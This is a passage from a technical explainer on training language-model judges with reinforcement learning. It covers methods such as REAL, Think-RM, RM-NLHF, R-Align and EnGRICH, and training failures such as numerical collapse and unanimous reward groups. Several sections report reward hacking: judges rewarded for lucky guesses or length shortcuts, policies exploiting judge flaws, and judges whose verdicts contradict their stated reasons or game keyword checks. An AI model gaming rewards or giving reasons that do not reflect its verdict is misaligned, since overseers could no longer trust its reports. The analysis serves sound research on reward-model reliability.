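An obvious remedy is to subtract the squared error from the reward, so that a 4 costs 1 and a 1 costs 16. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, go further and use the judge's probabilities for every possible score. After the judge has written its reasoning $c$ about input $x$, its predicted score is the average

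$$\hat{y}_\theta(x,c) = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\, \pi_\theta(k \mid x,c)$$

where $\pi_\theta(k \mid x,c)$ is the probability that it writes the digit $k$. With $y^*$ for the correct rating, the reward is

$$r_\theta(x,c) = -\big(\hat{y}_\theta(x,c) - y^*\big)^2 + \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,c)$$

The second term, with weight $\lambda$, gives extra credit for putting a high probability on the correct rating itself.

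Suppose the correct rating is 5. After one piece of reasoning, the judge assigns 90% probability to 5 and 10% to 4, so its predicted score is 4.9 and the squared error is 0.01. After another, it assigns 60% to 5 and 40% to 3, so the predicted score is 4.2 and the squared error is 0.64. A reward based on the most likely score would be equal for both, since that score is 5 each time, but REAL gives the first piece of reasoning more credit.

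#### The gradient

The ordinary policy gradient assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the model's weights. Here it does, because the judge's own probabilities appear in it. The average reward is a sum over all possible reasoning, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\, r_\theta(x,c) = \sum_c r_\theta(x,c)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,c)$$

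Applying the same logarithm identity as before to the first sum turns both sums into averages over sampled reasoning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\; r_\theta(x,c)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,c)\big]$$

The first part is the usual policy gradient, which makes reasoning more likely if it leads to a good prediction. The second is supervised learning, which holds the reasoning fixed and adjusts the score probabilities directly. In practice, the researchers replace the reward in the first part with an advantage, which subtracts the average reward of the other assessments of the same input. They also multiply the second part by 0.01.

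#### The results

The researchers trained on about 100,000 scored answers from Feedback Collection, a dataset built with GPT-4, so the training labels are not human ratings. They tested the judges on four benchmarks whose reference scores came from people or GPT-4. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with those scores, multiplied by 100:

| Training | Mistral, 7B | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen3, 32B |
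|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, REAL's starting point | 63.2 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for an exact match | 64.1 | 63.2 | – |
| REAL | 67.9 | 67.0 | 71.0 |

On the test set most similar to the training data, the 7-billion-parameter REAL judge scored 93.2, slightly below its starting point of 93.9. Its gains came from the other three benchmarks. REAL took about as much computing as ordinary reinforcement learning, roughly 100 GPU-hours at this size.

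The contrast between predicting 4 and predicting 1 does not explain these gains. When the researchers based the 7-billion-parameter judge's reward on the squared error of its most likely score, it reached 63.4, no better than with the exact-match reward. They point out that the fine-tuned judge already gave the correct score in many of its assessments, and these all earned the same reward. JudgeLRM did benefit from extra rewards for closeness and confidence in its written scores, but it started from an ordinary chat model, whose scores probably varied more.

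In Zhang and colleagues' tests, REAL's new reward seemed to matter far more than its two-part gradient, although they attribute its success to combining the two. Without the supervised part of the gradient, the 7-billion-parameter judge still reached 67.3. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from an ordinary policy-gradient method by computing the reward from the score probabilities and treating it as a fixed number.

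Averaging over the probabilities also makes exact ties very unlikely, since two answers would need identical averages. It also suits disputed ratings: if half the raters say 3 and half say 5, the squared error is lowest at 4, whereas an exact-match reward favours predicting either 3 or 5. But if the ratings are systematically biased, REAL will learn that bias too.

Developers with individual ratings could instead turn them into pairs and ignore how far apart the ratings are. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), earlier researchers found that pairs worked better than regression for mathematical reasoning and for ranking speech quality, while neither was consistently better on Atari games. Testing both methods on held-out human ratings seems wiser than assuming the extra detail in a rating will help.

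### Think-RM: training a policy directly on comparisons

A developer who already has a good pairwise judge can use it to train a policy, without replacing it with a single-score judge. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) feeds a pairwise judge's comparisons directly into the advantage formula.

One study trained 8-billion-parameter judges on human preferences from *HelpSteer2-Preference*. A larger reasoning model wrote ten assessments of each pair, and the judges learned to imitate the longest one whose verdict matched the human label. They were then trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO). One version gives a plain verdict, and the other predicts the strength of the preference, from −3 to 3 without zero. The second version earns 1 for the exact strength, 0.5 for only the right direction and 0 otherwise. For the plain-verdict judge, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on HelpSteer3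 from 71.5% to 73.3% and shortened its assessments from about 1,590 tokens to 1,120.

#### From comparisons to advantages

GRPO's advantage uses only differences between rewards. With $G$ outputs for the same prompt,

$$R_i - \text{mean}(R) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_i - R_j)$$

and the standard deviation can also be written in terms of these differences. Hong and colleagues replace each $R_i - R_j$ with $d_{ij}$, the judge's verdict on how much better output $i$ is than output $j$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage becomes

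$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{\sum_j d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\frac{G}{2(G-1)}\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2}}$$

Suppose the judge prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 2 and A to C by 3. The sums are 4 for A, 1 for B and −5 for C, and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 28} \approx 4.58$. The advantages are 0.87, 0.22 and −1.09, which GRPO would also give for single scores of 3, 2 and 0 if it used the same version of the standard deviation. Unlike single scores, comparisons can also contradict each other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by 1, the advantages are zero.

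A plain verdict doesn't show how much better one answer is than the other, so the researchers divide it by the length of the judge's reasoning. A verdict reached in 500 tokens counts four times as much as one that took 2,000, because they assume that longer reasoning means the answers are closer in quality. This seems doubtful for mathematics, where one answer may be clearly wrong but take a long time to check.

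The judge's position bias also affects this method. The judge compares each pair only once, so the order of the pair can change the advantages. Judging both orders and averaging the results would help, but would require twice as many comparisons.

#### What the policies gained

The researchers used 3,000 prompts from HH-RLHF to train policies, with four outputs per prompt and therefore six comparisons. GPT-4 then compared the policies' answers with a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark:

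| Reward used to train the policy | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.5 | 31.1 |
| Scalar reward model | 27.5 | 33.1 |
| Pairwise judge, fine-tuned on human-written reasons | 31.9 | 40.3 |
| Think-RM, plain verdicts | 31.6 | 47.2 |
| Think-RM, preference strengths | 31.9 | 42.7 |

Comparisons can train a policy, but it is harder to say whether they train it better than single scores, because the only single-score model here was also the only one that didn't write an assessment. Think-RM, which reasons at greater length, had a higher raw win rate than the simpler fine-tuned judge, but its answers were also longer, and it had no advantage once the benchmark adjusted for length.

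Saving computation becomes a stronger reason to use single scores as the groups grow. When Song and colleagues trained policies, their single-score judge took 210 seconds per step, compared with 560 for RM-R1. The single-score judge needed 22 more hours of training than the pairwise judge but saved 61 hours afterwards. When they used the saved computation to average four scores per output, the resulting policy also did better on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, than the policy trained with RM-R1.

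## Rewarding sound reasons as well as correct verdicts

Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts also rewards lucky guesses. Suppose a judge can identify the better answer in 40% of pairs and guesses on the other 60%. Half of the guesses are correct, so the judge is right 70% of the time. Guesses then account for 43% of the rewarded verdicts (30 of every 70), and the reward reinforces whatever the judge wrote before them.

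The 43% figure understates the problem with GRPO. Pairs on which all the assessments agree give no training signal, so nearly all the signal comes from pairs on which the judge guesses. Credit for random guesses averages out, but a shortcut that beats chance even slightly gains credit steadily. One example is praising the longer answer when people chose it in 55% of pairs.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare judges' critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques of the same pairs. When the verdict was correct, the critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. On maths problems, where a correct guess is much less likely, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

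Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a judge gave 25% of the reasons people gave before such training and 21% after. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in a 14-billion-parameter judge. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share hardly changed in an 8-billion-parameter judge.

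Unsound reasons matter most when the judge is used to train a policy, since the policy will exploit whatever the judge responds to. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with each of two judges of nearly equal accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The policy's reward rose under both judges, but its benchmark scores improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B. The two judges differ in other ways too, so unsound reasons may not fully explain the gap in benchmark scores.

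### RM-NLHF: similarity to a human critique

The method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for reasons that resemble a person's:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is correct} \end{cases}$$

$\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. A language model, GPT-5 mini, picks out the decisive arguments in the judge's and the human's critiques and counts the matches. Precision is the share of the judge's arguments that match a human one, recall is the share of the human arguments that the judge gave, and the F1 score combines them. $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if F1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If a person gave two decisive arguments and the judge gives three, with one match, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the judge gets no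 bonus. With two matches, F1 is 0.8 and the judge gets the bonus.

The researchers tested two ways of checking the judge's critiques, using 49 that they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 mini assessed 86% of them correctly when it compared their decisive arguments with those in human critiques, and 49% when it was simply asked whether each critique was correct. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the judge learned to pile up criticisms.

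Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs have human critiques, all from HelpSteer3. For the rest, a separate scalar model called MetaRM predicts the reward from the pair and the judge's critique. The researchers train MetaRM on the HelpSteer3 pairs by minimising the squared error of its predictions. Because the judge's critiques change during training, they update MetaRM at every step before using its predictions. A fixed version became steadily less accurate. The updates and extra scoring made each training step take 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter judge.

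### RC-GRPO and R-Align: agreement with reference reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a stricter reward, in a method that later work calls RC-GRPO. GPT-5 first splits each human explanation in HelpSteer3 into separate, concrete points and drops vague ones. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance, and another language model matches them to the human points, one to one, so that a single broad reason can't count several times. The reward is

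$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{|R_h|} \sum_k P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k)$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, $|R_h|$ is the number of human points, $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match.

Suppose the human gave three points and the judge lists four reasons, of which the first and third match. With a correct verdict, the reward is $(1 + 2/3)/3 \approx 0.56$. If the third and fourth reasons matched instead, the reward would be $(1/3 + 2/4)/3 \approx 0.28$. The judge therefore gets a higher reward by putting the important reasons first. Multiplication makes this reward harsher than RM-NLHF's bonus, because a correct verdict with no matching reason earns nothing, as a wrong verdict does.

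R-Align's reward is also all-or-nothing. The judge earns 1 if its verdict is correct and its reasons cover the decisive points of a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. Lai and colleagues trained the judge with PPO on HelpSteer3 and on the same kinds of chat, code and maths pairs as RM-R1. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the reference explanations, and an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the judge's reasons against them during training.

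For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined the explanations of several human raters. For the other datasets, it was given only the labelled verdict and had to justify it. Hints of this kind produced shortcuts in DeepSeek-GRM's training data. Gemini was instructed to support the label in every case, and to cite tone or formatting if it found no important difference. When a label is wrong, the judge can therefore earn its reward only by reproducing a fluent defence of the mistake.

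The method improved the reasons by its own measure. Among the 14-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 29.2% had unsound reasons, compared with 46.9% after training on verdicts alone. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and also scored the reasons against them, so part of the improvement may be that the judge's reasons became more like Gemini's. People who repeated the check on 53 examples mostly agreed with Gemini's decisions (an F1 of 0.90), but they used the same references.

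### EnGRICH: a checklist for each pair

A judge can use a checklist of what to look for in a particular pair. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Rubric-ARM, which trains a checklist writer and a judge alternately, and reported gains of 4.7% across benchmarks. The checklist writer learns only from whether verdicts are correct, and developers must run both models whenever they use the judge.

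EnGRICH, from October 2026, starts from human critiques instead and needs only the judge once training is over. Li and colleagues have critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 pairs. Two helper models, built on the same base model as the judge, extend what those critiques contain to the other 48,000:

- The checklist writer reads the question and both answers, and writes one to five specific claims, for example that answer B gets a multiplication wrong.
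- The checker reads the judge's critique and marks each claim as matched, missing or incorrect. "Incorrect" means that the judge contradicted the claim, for example by calling B's multiplication correct.

With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the score for the critique, called Keypoint-F1, is

$$P = \frac{m}{m+e}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{m+u+e}, \qquad q = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

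If a judge has three matched points, one missing and one incorrect, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and $q = 6/9 \approx 0.67$. Dropping the false claim would turn the incorrect point into a missing one and raise $q$ to 0.75, because $q$ penalizes an error more than an omission. Correcting the claim would raise $q$ to 0.89.

The full reward for an assessment is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the format is valid but the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda q & \text{if the format is valid and the verdict is correct} \end{cases}$$

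with $\lambda = 0.5$. The critique in the example earns 1.33 with a correct verdict and 0 with a wrong one.

Keypoint-F1 counts only the points on the checklist, so it does not penalize a judge for false claims about anything else, although the word "precision" suggests otherwise. In principle this rewards a judge for writing more, but EnGRICH's assessments were about as long as those of the other trained judges.

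#### Why a wrong verdict earns nothing extra

Under this reward, an assessment that identifies most of the important points but chooses the wrong answer earns no more than a nonsensical one. This is acceptable partly because it should be rare. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. A judge that could earn the bonus regardless of its verdict would also have less incentive to make the verdict follow from the critique. When *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

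The restriction also guarantees that every correct assessment scores at least 1 point more than any wrong one with a valid format, however well written. Removing the restriction from RM-NLHF lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 63.4% to 62.8%, but the model's critiques stopped becoming more similar to human ones later in training.

The bonus still gives GRPO something to learn from when every verdict is correct. If two critiques with correct verdicts have Keypoint-F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.33, their rewards are 1.33 and 1.17, and the better one gets the higher advantage. Li and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing would make a small difference in critique quality count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong verdict.

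#### Guided revision

When all eight assessments of a pair are wrong, they all earn 0, and the bonus doesn't change that. EnGRICH then picks one at random and asks the judge to revise it. The prompt includes the checklist and the checker's marks, but not the correct verdict or the fact that the first one was wrong. If the revised verdict is correct, the revision replaces the original. For example, a revision with a Keypoint-F1 of 0.67 earns a reward of 1.33, which raises the group's average to 0.17. The revision then gets an advantage of about 1.17, and each of the other seven gets −0.17.

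The judge won't have a checklist after training, so the update makes the revised text more likely given only the original question and answers. This text may be improbable without the checklist, so Li and colleagues reduce its effect by replacing the probability ratio $\rho$ with $\rho/(\rho + 0.1)$. At the start of an update, $\rho$ is 1 and the slope of this function is 0.08, so the revision's gradient is weighted about a twelfth as much as that of an ordinary assessment with the same advantage. Most of the recovered signal comes from making the seven wrong assessments less likely, rather than from imitating the good one.

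A judge can correct its verdict without improving its reasoning. There are only two verdicts, so a judge that sees several points marked "incorrect" will be right if it switches to the other one.

#### Training the checklist writer

The checklist writer first learns to imitate checklists derived from the human critiques. It then continues to learn during the judge's training. For each pair it writes several checklists, and the checker uses each one to score the same eight critiques. A checklist earns

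$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{P}} \log \sigma(q_i - q_j)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of critique pairs in which $i$ should rank above $j$, and $q_i$ is the score of critique $i$ under that checklist. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, with the sign reversed. Critiques with correct verdicts should rank above those with wrong ones. On the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the human-derived checklist also ranks critiques whose verdicts are equally correct.

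### How much the verdicts improve

Each method's developers compared it with the same judge trained on verdicts alone. The table gives average accuracy:

| Method | Base model | Benchmarks | Verdict reward only | With reward for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Seven, including HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2 | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| RC-GRPO | Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench, JudgeBench | 76.8 | 82.9 |
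| RC-GRPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench, JudgeBench | 80.3 | 84.6 |
| R-Align | Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2, PPE Preference | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| R-Align | Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2, PPE Preference | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| EnGRICH | Qwen3-4B | Seven, including HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| EnGRICH | Gemma 3 12B | Seven, including HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench | 67.4 | 70.3 |

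The RM-NLHF paper reports an overall score of 64.8% for its judge, 3.2 points above the verdict-only judge, but the first score averages six benchmarks and the second averages seven. Over all seven, the gain is 1.9 points.

RC-GRPO's gains are the largest, and most of them come from JudgeBench, where the 14-billion-parameter judge rose from 70.0% to 79.1%. They did not carry over to the one independent comparison, in which Li and colleagues reran both earlier methods on their own base models. RC-GRPO averaged 65.9% on Qwen3-4B and 66.6% on Gemma 3 12B, while RM-NLHF averaged 66.3% and 67.2%. Neither clearly beat the verdict reward alone. RC-GRPO was at a disadvantage because it needs human reasons and could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs. The models were also smaller, and developers of a new method have little incentive to tune competing ones. Even so, I would expect this kind of reward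 to add two or three points rather than six.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques, according to GPT-5.5's comparison with human critiques:

| Version | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, Gemma 3 12B | Unreliable, Qwen3-4B | Unreliable, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 |
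| No guided revision | 68.3 | 69.3 | 30.5 | 19.9 |
| No Keypoint-F1 bonus | 66.9 | 68.2 | 34.2 | 25.8 |
| Bonus and revision only on pairs with human critiques | 67.2 | 67.4 | 32.7 | 22.1 |
| Checklist writer fixed after imitation | 66.2 | 66.7 | 33.9 | 23.0 |

In the last row, where the checklist writer had only imitated human-derived checklists, EnGRICH was about as accurate as a judge trained on verdicts alone, slightly better with one base model and slightly worse with the other. The gain appears only when the checklist writer keeps learning, and for four-fifths of the pairs it learns only from whether the verdict was correct. Human critiques may well give the checklist writer a necessary start, but on this evidence they aren't enough by themselves.

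### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

All these rewards depend only on the text, so a judge could pick a winner from superficial cues, write the reasons that people usually give in such cases, and still receive the full bonus. Writing the reasons first lets them shape the verdict but doesn't ensure that they do. The judge that learned to contradict its own reasons clearly shows that a verdict need not follow from the reasons given. Researchers could test directly whether the reasons shape the verdict by altering the critique, for instance by moving a reported error from answer A to answer B, and checking whether the verdict changes with it. None of the experiments above included this test.

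The gains in accuracy are indirect evidence that the judge's verdicts depend on its written reasons. But learning to name the important differences between answers might also improve how the judge processes the answers in general, which could make its verdicts more accurate even if they don't depend on those reasons.

It is easier to show that the critiques contain useful information. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the RM-NLHF judge chose the two best of several answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro combined them into a new answer using a critique from either RM-NLHF or the verdict-only judge. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the new answer was correct 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the verdict-only judge's. Simply taking RM-NLHF's top-ranked answer out of eight gave 86.0%, so the verdict-only judge's critiques apparently did more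 harm than good. This difference would matter to someone who reads critiques to find errors, even if the verdicts were equally accurate.

Rewarding agreement with a reference also penalises a judge that finds a different good reason. Lai and colleagues raise this objection and answer that strong models rarely fail their check, so good reasoning must usually converge. GPT-5 with reasoning failed it on only 12% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts. But those references came from another language model. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* compared leading models with the points that people had made, and even the best model recovered only about 40% of those points. This second figure makes convergence look much less certain, although the two measures differ and a judge may miss a minor human point without reasoning badly.

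EnGRICH also depends on a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, which turned the human critiques into checklists and marked the examples the checker learned from. The verdict-only judge had no such help, so some of EnGRICH's three-point gain may come from Qwen3.7-Max rather than from people. Li and colleagues found that results improved as they raised the number of human critiques from 0 to 12,000, but the number of Qwen3.7-Max's annotations rose too. Having Qwen3.7-Max write checklists for the same 12,000 pairs without seeing the human critiques would separate its contribution from that of the critiques.

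## How training fails and how to recognise it

Some failed training runs end in garbled text, which is easy to notice. In others, the reward keeps rising while the judge or critic gets worse. The same symptom can also have different causes. For example, a judge's assessments may get shorter because it has become more concise or because it has started guessing.

### Numerical collapse

In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to compare two answers to a question about an image. They first tried Reinforce++, an algorithm related to PPO that has no value network and normalises advantages over a whole batch. The run collapsed at around step 150. The loss became NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation), and the model wrote garbled text until it reached the maximum length.

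Part of the cause is that PPO's clipping doesn't limit the loss when the advantage is negative and the token has become more likely. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a token's log-probability rises from −10 to −0.1, so its probability goes from about 0.005% to 90%. The ratio is $e^{9.9} \approx 19{,}930$. With an advantage of −1, PPO takes the smaller of −19,930 and −1.2, so the loss on this one token is 19,930, and its gradient grows by the same factor. A still larger ratio can overflow to infinity, and a single infinite value can spread NaN through the whole model at the next update.

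Such jumps should be rare within one batch, but they become more likely when developers take several updates from each batch and drop the KL penalty. R1-Reward sets this penalty to zero.

Normalised advantages can make the problem worse. Suppose 255 of the 256 outputs in a batch earn 1 and one earns 0. The mean is 0.996 and the standard deviation 0.062, so the last output's advantage is

$$\frac{0 - 0.996}{0.0624} \approx -16$$

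The 255 successes get an advantage of 0.06 each, so the one mistake weighs as much as all of them together. If its label is wrong, the largest advantage in the batch trains the model in the wrong direction. GRPO is less exposed because it normalises within small groups. No advantage in a group of $G$ outputs can be larger than $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight outputs and 3.87 for sixteen.

### StableReinforce

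Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm, StableReinforce, limits both quantities. It clamps the logarithm of the ratio before taking the exponential, which keeps the ratio between 0.001 and 1,000. A token whose ratio would fall outside that range gets a constant ratio instead, so it has no gradient. A ratio of 900 is within the range, so it still has its full effect when the advantage is negative.

The algorithm also zeroes any normalised advantage below −3 or above 3, so the lone mistake in the example above would no longer affect training. But if the reward takes only two values, every wrong verdict falls outside this range when more than 90% of the batch is correct. The filter then discards all the mistakes, and the judge learns only from its correct verdicts. R1-Reward made such batches less likely by training on pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged at least once.

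On VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons involving images, the model scored 64.8% before reinforcement learning and 71.9% after training with the full method. It scored 69.0% when trained without the advantage filter and 67.4% without the limit on the ratio. Both weakened versions finished training, so either safeguard alone was apparently enough to prevent a crash. But their training was less stable and, unlike the full method's, their outputs didn't settle at a shorter length.

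### Verdicts that contradict the reasoning

R1-Reward's developers often saw reasoning that favoured the second answer followed by a verdict for the first. A reward for the verdict alone reinforces such a contradiction whenever the verdict is correct. They therefore had another model check whether the reasoning and verdict agreed, and used the reward

$$R = R_{\text{result}}\,(1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

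where each part is 1 or 0. In a valid format, a correct verdict earns 2 if it follows from the reasoning and 1.5 if it contradicts it. A wrong verdict earns 0.5 either way, so the model can't make up for a mistake by being consistent. Zhang and colleagues call this reward necessary, and report that models trained without it hallucinated too much for stable evaluation. They give no scores for those models.

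Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, measured the effect of rewarding a critic when its reasoning and verdict agree. Their critic judges whether a computer-using agent's next action is correct. After ordinary GRPO, its reasoning and verdict agreed 90.5% of the time. Adding a small reward for consistency raised this to 99.6% but did not improve accuracy, which went from 66.1% to 65.3% on 738 human-labelled examples, a difference of six.

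The 99.6% figure probably overstates how well the method works. Wu and colleagues judge the direction of the reasoning mainly by counting words such as "valid" and "incorrect", and they used the same count for the reward, so a critic could score well by choosing the right words. *IVT-Guard* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated content, uses a better check: it removes the verdict and asks another model which verdict the remaining reasoning supports. Training penalises the detector more for a wrong verdict when its reasoning supports the correct one than for a correct verdict that contradicts its reasoning.

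None of these checks shows that the reasons produced the verdict. The reasoning can also be consistent because it has no substance. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found an example of this in puzzle solvers, not judges. It trained small models with a reward for the answer alone, and on one kind of puzzle their "reasoning" merely restated the task.

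### Groups with identical rewards

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every assessment earns the same reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of this for a reward of 1 or 0:

$$P(\text{identical rewards}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the chance that one assessment is correct. With eight assessments, this is 43% at 90% accuracy, 6% at 70% and under 1% at 50%.

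A judge's average accuracy can hide how many of its groups have identical rewards, because some pairs are much easier than others. Suppose a judge is always right on half of its pairs and right 40% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy is 70%, but 51% of its groups have identical rewards.

Larger groups help only up to a point. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems that a language model had attempted 64 times each. The share of groups with identical rewards was 44% with eight attempts, 32% with sixteen and 17% with 64. For 11% of the problems, the model's 64 attempts had either all succeeded or all failed, so no group size up to 64 would help.

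When all the answers in a group get the same reward, the visible symptom is that the reward stops improving although the judge still makes mistakes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a KL penalty in the loss still acts on these groups. It can therefore pull the model back towards its starting point, with no reward signal to oppose it. In that work, an assistant learned nothing from GRPO training on 30 prompts, and the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They suspect that identical rewards were to blame, but didn't report how common they were.

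*SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a measure for this purpose, the share of prompts whose rewards vary within the group. For judges, it would help to count separately the groups that are entirely right and those that are entirely wrong. A growing share of entirely right groups means the judge has mastered most of its data. Pairs that stay entirely wrong may be too difficult or mislabelled.

A different problem is that nearly unanimous groups produce smaller updates than evenly split ones. Bay and Yearick show that the size of GRPO's update for a group of $G$ outputs, $k$ of them correct, is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it would be proportional to the variance. A group of eight with seven correct produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group's under GRPO, but only 44% as large without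 the division.

This extra weight can help with hard pairs, but it can also do harm when a label is wrong. If the judge usually picks the better answer in a mislabelled pair, the one assessment that picks the worse answer matches the label and gets an advantage of 2.65.

### Filtering and resampling

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups with identical rewards and samples new prompts until the batch is full. If 43% of groups have identical rewards, the judge has to write about 1.75 times as many assessments. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports 78% for its judge, which would require 4.5 times as many. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single success probability. The simulated model learned fastest per step with resampling, but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

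*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) surveys methods that use less compute. Developers can skip prompts whose past rewards suggest they will be uninformative, reuse prompts that recently gave mixed rewards, or draw more samples for uncertain prompts. But past results go out of date. *Where Groups Split* (2026) notes that a prompt's pass rate determines how likely its group is to be unanimous now, but poorly predicts how that likelihood will change. EnGRICH's guided revision instead recovers some groups in which every verdict was wrong.

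All these methods except guided revision change what the judge trains on. Suppose 80% of the pairs are easy, with 95% accuracy, and 20% are hard, with 50% accuracy. About a third of the easy groups and nearly all of the hard ones have mixed rewards. Filtering out the groups without mixed rewards therefore raises the share of hard pairs in the batch from 20% to 42%.

With maths problems, filtering out examples that the model consistently gets right or wrong concentrates training where it has most to learn. With human preferences, the hard pairs that remain probably include many on which people disagreed, so the judge may spend much of its training trying to predict labels that are close to random. Filtering also removes some labelling mistakes, because it discards pairs on which the judge confidently and consistently disagrees with the label. A developer could check a sample of the retained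 pairs by hand, or compare how strongly raters disagreed on retained and discarded pairs.

If the filter removes easy pairs at every step, a pair comes back into training as soon as the judge starts to get it wrong. If developers remove easy pairs only once, before training, those pairs never return, so the judge could get worse at them unnoticed. In either case, accuracy on the filtered batch is a poor measure of accuracy on the whole dataset.

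### Runaway length and broken format

In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to choose the best of two to four answers to questions about images. They first fine-tuned it on long examples of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward for correct verdicts and 10% for correct format. During reinforcement learning, the accuracy reward rose steadily, but the format reward levelled off or fell.

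The outputs that failed the format check contained repeated text and reasoning that went on too long or never ended. The researchers think the reward often favoured longer responses, and that the model had seen too little long text in its original training to handle them. Giving zero reward to any output longer than 1,024 tokens solved the problem, and both parts of the reward then rose steadily. The training labels were synthetic, but this failure doesn't seem to depend on that.

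The combined reward would have hidden the failure for a while, since accuracy made up most of it. Overlong reasoning can also be mistaken for worse judgement, because an assessment that reaches the output limit has no verdict and counts as wrong. Recording how many outputs reach the limit distinguishes the two problems.

### Reasoning that shrinks to a guess

Assessments can also become too short. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, trained judges on human yes-or-no labels from Netflix, such as whether a user's request was sensitive. The reward depended only on the verdict. After about 70 steps of GRPO, the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model suddenly became much shorter. On the sensitivity task, the average length fell from about 300 tokens to 170, and the F1 score fell from 0.805 to 0.749, almost the same as the 0.748 the model had scored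 before training without reasoning.

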